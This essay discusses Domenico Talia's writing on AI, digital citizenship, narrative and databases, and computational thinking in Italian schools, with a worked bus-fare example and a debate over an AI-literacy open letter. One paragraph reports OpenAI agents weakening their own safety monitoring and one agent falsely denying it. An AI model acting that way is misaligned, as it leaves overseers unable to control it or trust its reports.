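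The laboratories did not pause. *Intelligenza artificiale, rallentare sviluppo è velleitario* (Consuelo, 2026), an article on a Calabrian news site, reports that Gianluigi Greco, the rector of Talia's own University of Calabria, calls slowing the development of AI *velleitario*, or wishful thinking. Talia had already conceded much of this when he said that nobody can stop innovation, but the two differ over whether an exception is possible. Events so far support Greco's view, at least on voluntary pauses. The letter's signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, and no government has tried that.

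The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Erik Brynjolfsson also signed the extinction statement. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to another cause, such as a weak economy.

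Neither study shows the large-scale replacement of workers that Talia mentioned to Tgcom24 as a possibility. He made a more modest prediction to Rociola, that AI would change the work of hundreds of millions of people. Employment figures are a poor test of that prediction, because a translator who now corrects machine translations all day still counts as employed, even though her job has changed completely and may pay less. Talia was right to single out intellectual work, since programming and writing are among the jobs most exposed to language models.

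His remark that people might not understand why these systems do certain things has held up best. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

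Nobody had asked these agents to evade supervision, so the episodes do not fit any of the four misuses that Talia listed when he signed the extinction statement. They are closer to the value alignment problem in his book, where a system pursues its task in a way its makers did not want. Two weakened monitors are far less serious than human extinction, but they make it harder to argue that the only danger comes from what people decide to do with AI.

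## What does Talia want citizens and schools to learn?

Digital citizenship means the rights, duties and knowledge a person needs to take part in a society run through digital systems. Talia writes mainly about the knowledge. In the abstract of his 2019 book, he treats awareness of the digital revolution as the start of a "path of knowledge". In *L'impero dell'algoritmo* he hopes for a "civic and ethical use" of new technologies. Mazzotti quotes this phrase and adds that such use requires spreading knowledge.

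Talia writes for readers who are not mathematicians and does not expect them to become programmers. La Ragione's reviewer ends by advising readers to understand algorithms so they can use them without being used. This sounds like Talia's advice, but it is the reviewer's own.

He is much vaguer about institutions. The 2019 abstract lists "open data and public innovation" among the book's topics. Open data are records that anyone may reuse, such as a city's published bus timetables, and they give citizens information to query that no platform controls. The 2023 abstract adds ethical principles for programming, which concern anyone who trains programmers. Neither abstract includes demands on ministries or universities. His 2023 column for Key4biz is about journalism, as its title shows, and his *Giornale di storia* essay does not mention schools. In that essay, he says individuals must study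 how the stories they read online are formed.

### Narrative as a technology

Talia begins the essay by calling narrative itself a technology, a word most people would apply to the books, newspapers and films that tell stories. He does so because people invented narrative as a systematic way of treating a subject. Algorithms, music and mathematical theories are immaterial technologies in the same sense. He follows the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, among others, in holding that people use narrative to extract meaning from the chaotic flow of events, or to impose meaning on it. He doesn't say which. But when he later complains about manipulation, he has to assume that some stories fit the events better than others, and that is hard to maintain if all meaning is imposed.

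He then discusses the media theorist Lev Manovich, who argued in *The Language of New Media* (2001) that the database is the characteristic cultural form of the information society. For Manovich, making a work in new media can mean building an interface to a database. Talia points out that computer scientists use "database" for software that manages structured data, but Manovich means any digital store. Talia adopts the wider sense and counts everything online as one enormous database.

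To explain how databases differ from books, Talia borrows two terms from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure and the critic Roland Barthes. In the sentence "The widow sold the house", the five words, in order, form a syntagm. The words the writer could have used instead, such as "rented" for "sold", form a paradigm. A book contains the syntagm and leaves readers to imagine the paradigm, while a database stores the paradigm and has no syntagm until someone queries it. Talia takes this contrast from Hayles's summary of Manovich. He adds that a database offers no alternatives beyond what it contains, which gives some power to whoever decides what to store, even before anyone ranks anything.

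The reader of a database becomes a kind of writer, with more narrative freedom than books gave her, provided she knows how to use it. But Talia thinks the quality suffers. He argues that traditional narrative rests on reflection and selection, while online narrative rests on immediacy, improvisation and often incompetence, and nobody checks it. Old stories become items in the archive like any other and lose their role as guides. He compares the new narrative to Oedipus, who killed his father without meaning to and got the throne.

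This comparison is unfair to the web because Talia sets the best of print against the average of what people post, when printers have always published plenty of hasty and false material too. He gives no figures for either. He is more careful elsewhere in the essay, where he grants that some online narratives deserve appreciation and calls the new form "not necessarily better", a much weaker claim than calling it worse.

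In the last part, Talia responds to Hayles, who argued in 2007 that database and narrative are "natural symbionts" because a human has to tell a story about data to explain what they mean. He replies that algorithms have started telling these stories too, with GPT-3 as his most striking example. He was right, as anyone can now give a language model a table of figures and ask for the story in it. He ends by saying that people must decide whether to govern the database or let it govern them. To govern it they have to study it, and he cites Francis Bacon's maxim that people can do only as much as they know.

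Language models make this advice harder to follow. Someone who learns how a database works can write her own queries, but a language model has no table of records to query, and knowing SQL won't help her understand why it wrote one sentence and not another.

### The cheapest way to the beach

Computational thinking is the nearest thing in Italian schools to what Talia advises. It means stating a problem so that a person or a machine can solve it by explicit steps. The usual definition goes back to Jan Cuny, Larry Snyder and Jeannette Wing. According to *Informatica nella scuola* (2017), the work in progress that supposedly contains this definition cannot be found in the literature, and the exact definition was still being debated after more than 400 articles in the ACM's digital library alone. Some computer scientists question the whole idea, as suggested by the title of Lodi, Martini and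 Nardelli's *Abbiamo davvero bisogno del pensiero computazionale?* ("Do we really need computational thinking?", 2017).

Italian governments have already made computational thinking part of school policy. A 2015 law lists it among schools' aims, according to ITD-CNR, the educational technology institute of Italy's National Research Council. National guidelines from 2018 count it among the cultural tools for citizenship, according to Creatori di futuro's *Il coding a scuola per lo sviluppo del pensiero computazionale*.

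A small task shows what a pupil learns. Suppose a girl wants to get from her village to the beach by bus as cheaply as possible. She can change at the market, the junction or both. A ticket from the village costs €2 to the market and €5 to the junction. A ticket from the market costs €1 to the junction and €7 to the beach, and a ticket from the junction to the beach costs €3.

She writes down the lowest total she has found so far for each place. Then she takes the unchecked place with the lowest total and sees whether travelling on from there lowers any other total. She repeats this until the beach is the unchecked place with the lowest total.

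| After checking buses from | Market | Junction | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| the village | €2 | €5 | none yet |
| the market | €2 | €3 | €9 |
| the junction | €2 | €3 | €6 |

The best trip goes through both stops and costs €6. She can also explain that she never has to reconsider the €2 for the market because any other way of getting there would start with the €5 ticket to the junction, and no ticket has a negative price. With only three routes, she could have compared them all by hand. But a journey of twenty stages with two buses to choose from at each has 2^20 routes, more than a million, and the method still checks only 40 buses.

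A pupil who can do this understands that the "best" result in a platform's ranking is best by some quantity that somebody chose. The same steps find the fastest trip if she replaces euros with minutes, or the trip most profitable for the company if it uses its own commission, counted so that a higher commission gives a lower number. Fornasari and colleagues want AI literacy to include seeing through claims of neutrality, and "best route" at the top of a list is such a claim. She cannot learn from the exercise which quantity the company chose, what it knows about her, or which routes it left out.

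### Whose words are on page 211?

One sentence in *L'impero dell'algoritmo* seems to count against teaching any of this. Mazzotti, citing page 211, writes that our current public conduct aims at total automatism and pushes for "the victory of computational thinking" at the expense of emotional thinking and of *coscienza*, which can mean conscience or consciousness.

The quoted words are probably Talia's, because Mazzotti names nobody else here. When he repeats something that Talia quotes from another writer, such as Isaiah Berlin on page 187 or Kevin Slavin on page 208, he names that writer. But the subject of the sentence, "our current public conduct", is outside the quotation marks and is Mazzotti's phrase, so the passage is evidence of what Talia fears but not of whom he blames.

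Teaching computational thinking is consistent with this fear if pupils also learn the method's limits. Suppose the girl's grandmother is coming to the beach and hates changing buses. The girl can add €3 to the cost of every change, and the steps will work as before. But she can't use the method to decide whether her grandmother's comfort is worth €3 or €30, or whether to put a price on it at all. The Berlin passage that Talia quotes is about this freedom to choose as one wishes because one wishes it. Talia presumably fears the habit of ignoring whatever has no number, and a pupil who has had to come up with the €3 herself may be less likely to develop it.

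School timetables make it harder to teach both informatics and the humanities, because an hour of programming replaces an hour of something else. Exercises with a checkable answer are also easier to mark than essays. In *L'utilità sociale dell'informatica*, a contributor to the Nexa mailing list argues that pupils should learn informatics to understand what a digital representation is, and should keep studying history, philosophy, literature and art because those subjects deal with how people use representations with one another.

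Talia would probably agree. He writes stories as well as software, and has written a memoir of a Calabrian village in the 1960s and 1970s. Il Quotidiano del Sud (2023) describes the villagers as *saggi ignoranti*, wise people without learning. That description is hard to reconcile with a belief that everything worth knowing can become an algorithm.

### What can an informed citizen do about a secret system?

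Bacon was writing about nature, whose laws stay the same after people work them out. Talia's use of him obscures the difficulty that the owner of a ranking can quickly change it once people have worked out its rules.

Still, the girl is not helpless. Suppose a travel app puts the trip through the junction alone, which costs €8 and takes 40 minutes, above the €6 trip, which takes 70. She knows at once that the app does not rank by price alone. Perhaps it adds *w* euros to the price for every minute of travel. Then the order makes sense if

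8 + 40*w* < 6 + 70*w*

which is true when *w* is more than 2/30, or about 7 cents a minute. That seems a fair price for a minute of anyone's time. But the app would show the same list if the company that runs the direct bus to the junction had paid for first place, and a single search cannot separate the two explanations. If she and her classmates run fifty searches, and that company's buses come first even when they are slower and dearer, neither time nor price can be the reason.

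This works because fares and times are public. Pupils have nothing public to check a social feed against, and each of them would see a different one. People can still sometimes influence what a feed shows. Feminist collectives in Mexico City have copied influencers' pastel style and popular hashtags so that Instagram ranks their posts about violence against women higher. Tusini, Bennato and Dentale, in *Dati e algoritmi tra disuguaglianze e resistenze*, bring together research on how people contest such systems and use them for their own ends. The collectives needed to know which posts Instagram promotes, which is far less than knowing how the feed works. Unfortunately, the manipulators Talia worries about can learn the same thing, and they usually have more money and time.

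Knowledge of this kind lets a citizen notice when a ranking is wrong, avoid it or occasionally exploit it, but like the rejected job applicant, she can change it only through the law. The new Italian school guidelines, which received a favourable opinion from the Council of State in 2025, at least include the principle that people must keep control over computer-based decisions that may significantly affect them, as Nardelli reports in *Informatica a scuola* (2025). A pupil who has learned that principle has a reason to complain about a bad ranking, as well as the skill to notice it.

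### The open letter of May 2026

Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, has long argued for this kind of teaching. In *Informatica e cittadino digitale* he presents informatics at school as preparation for future citizens. In May 2026 he helped promote an open letter whose signatories ask academic computer scientists to explain precisely what AI technologies are and are not. The signatories call this literacy work and part of their job. They write that AI systems that seem to reason are combining patterns learned from data, and that these systems are very good at reorganizing information but do not build models of the world as humans do.

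The project resembles Talia's in relying on experts to explain technology to everyone else. It is unclear whether he signed the letter. The opening exchanges about it on the Nexa list, *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), do not mention him, and the letter can't be taken as a statement of his views.

Giuseppe Attardi, a veteran of language processing research in Italy, refused to sign the letter. He considers training people to understand AI both obvious and too limited. He argues that a few American and Chinese companies decide where research goes, and that anyone who wants to steer the technology has to master it by building it. He wants a "CERN for AI", a physical European centre with its own researchers and computers, modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Andrea Bolioli correctly replied that people can sign the letter and still support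 such a centre. But Attardi's objection also points to a gap in Talia's remedy, because even people who understand AI perfectly have to take what the companies offer if they build none of it.

Attardi also objects that the letter presents disputed opinions as facts. He says that nobody has defined understanding "in the human sense", and that a system should be judged by whether it can do the tasks people give it. Nardelli answered that a simulated hurricane does not make anyone wet, and that someone who has read every novel but never felt love or hatred understands nothing of the world. That may be so, but this argument about experience does not show that a system can only rearrange what is in its data. When Attardi claimed that AI had already gone beyond this, another contributor, Giacomo Tesio, asked for a couple of reproducible examples. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which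 Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* five months later, is a good example because its construction was new and a proof-checking program can verify it.

The most useful exchange for an ordinary user was about the weather. Guido Vetere pointed out that Claude can answer a question about tomorrow's weather in Paris with a temperature and a chance of rain. Vetere argued that statistics about words could not supply those figures. The software around the model recognizes the request, calls a weather service and gives the result to the model to put into sentences. Another contributor asked whether the decision to call the service isn't itself based on probabilities. It may well be, but the forecast still comes from meteorologists, and a user relying on it needs to know that.

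The letter's signatories say these systems have no direct access to the world and cannot check anything for themselves. Someone who learned only that might distrust the forecast for the wrong reason. She might also trust an invented legal citation from the same program because she had once seen it get the weather right. Talia made the opposite mistake in 2023, when he said that chatbots answer directly from search engines. Users need to ask where a particular answer came from, and the correct reply can change with the next version of the software.
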